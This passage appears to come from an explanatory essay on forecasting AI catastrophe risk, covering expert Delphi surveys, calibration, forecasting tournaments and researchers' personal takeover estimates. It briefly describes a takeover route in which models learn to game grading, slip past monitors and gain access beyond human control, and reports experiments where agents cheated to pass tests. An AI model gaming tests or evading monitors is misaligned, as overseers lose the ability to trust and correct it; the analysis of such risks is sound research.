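Forecasters can also ask experts for the probability directly. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

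Adding these percentages doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. It could be much lower if the same few disasters would count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability.

The term "catastrophe" was also broad. It included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and severe damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues report that some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. An expert who added up the losses over five years might expect a catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

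The weakest input is the experts' *calibration*, meaning whether events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. The experts were specialists in AI risk with no known forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Part of the gap between the experts' estimates and the tournaments' comes from different definitions of the event, because one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

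It is almost impossible to check how well calibrated experts are on rare disasters, but researchers can test experts on related questions whose answers will soon be known. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how accurately forecasters predicted the results of a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

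The survey's figures are similar to Righetti's but not independent of them, because he used answers from the same 46 experts and 22 forecasters to choose some of his inputs.

### Personal estimates of catastrophe

Some researchers give their own estimates. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk.

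Estimates of such risks vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers surveyed in 2023 with the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard. The researchers gave a median chance of 5 per cent, and a mean of 16.2 per cent, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The audience's median answer before the event was about 50 per cent. Estimates also shift over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys.

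Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates don't come from counting incidents. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. For this to end in a takeover, the behaviour would have to persist in more capable systems, monitors would have to miss it, and the systems would need enough access that people could no longer stop them.

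Evidence about one of these steps can change the estimate. Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated to pass tests, support the first step of the argument but not the later ones. The number of deepfakes or robotaxi collisions has almost no bearing on any of the steps.

A record with no catastrophes doesn't refute these estimates either. A 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 1 per cent a year if it is spread evenly, so four years without a catastrophe would be 96 per cent likely. If the risk comes mainly from future models, as Hubinger's view of current ones suggests, those years are even weaker evidence against it. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so every forecaster will find no cases in the record.

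Sceptics reply that the numbers look more precise than the reasoning behind them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of physics, but AI forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1 per cent risk of extinction from a 0.01 per cent one.

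Another common reply is that many steps must go wrong before a disaster happens. If five independent steps each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. This calculation treats the whole problem as one AND gate, so it covers only a single route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a total of about 9 per cent. The disagreement is then about how many routes exist and how closely the steps depend on one another, which researchers can at least investigate.

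Waiting for the outcome may settle little. Suppose "high risk" means 30 per cent and a sceptic says 1 per cent. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, that outcome will favour the sceptic's estimate by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4.
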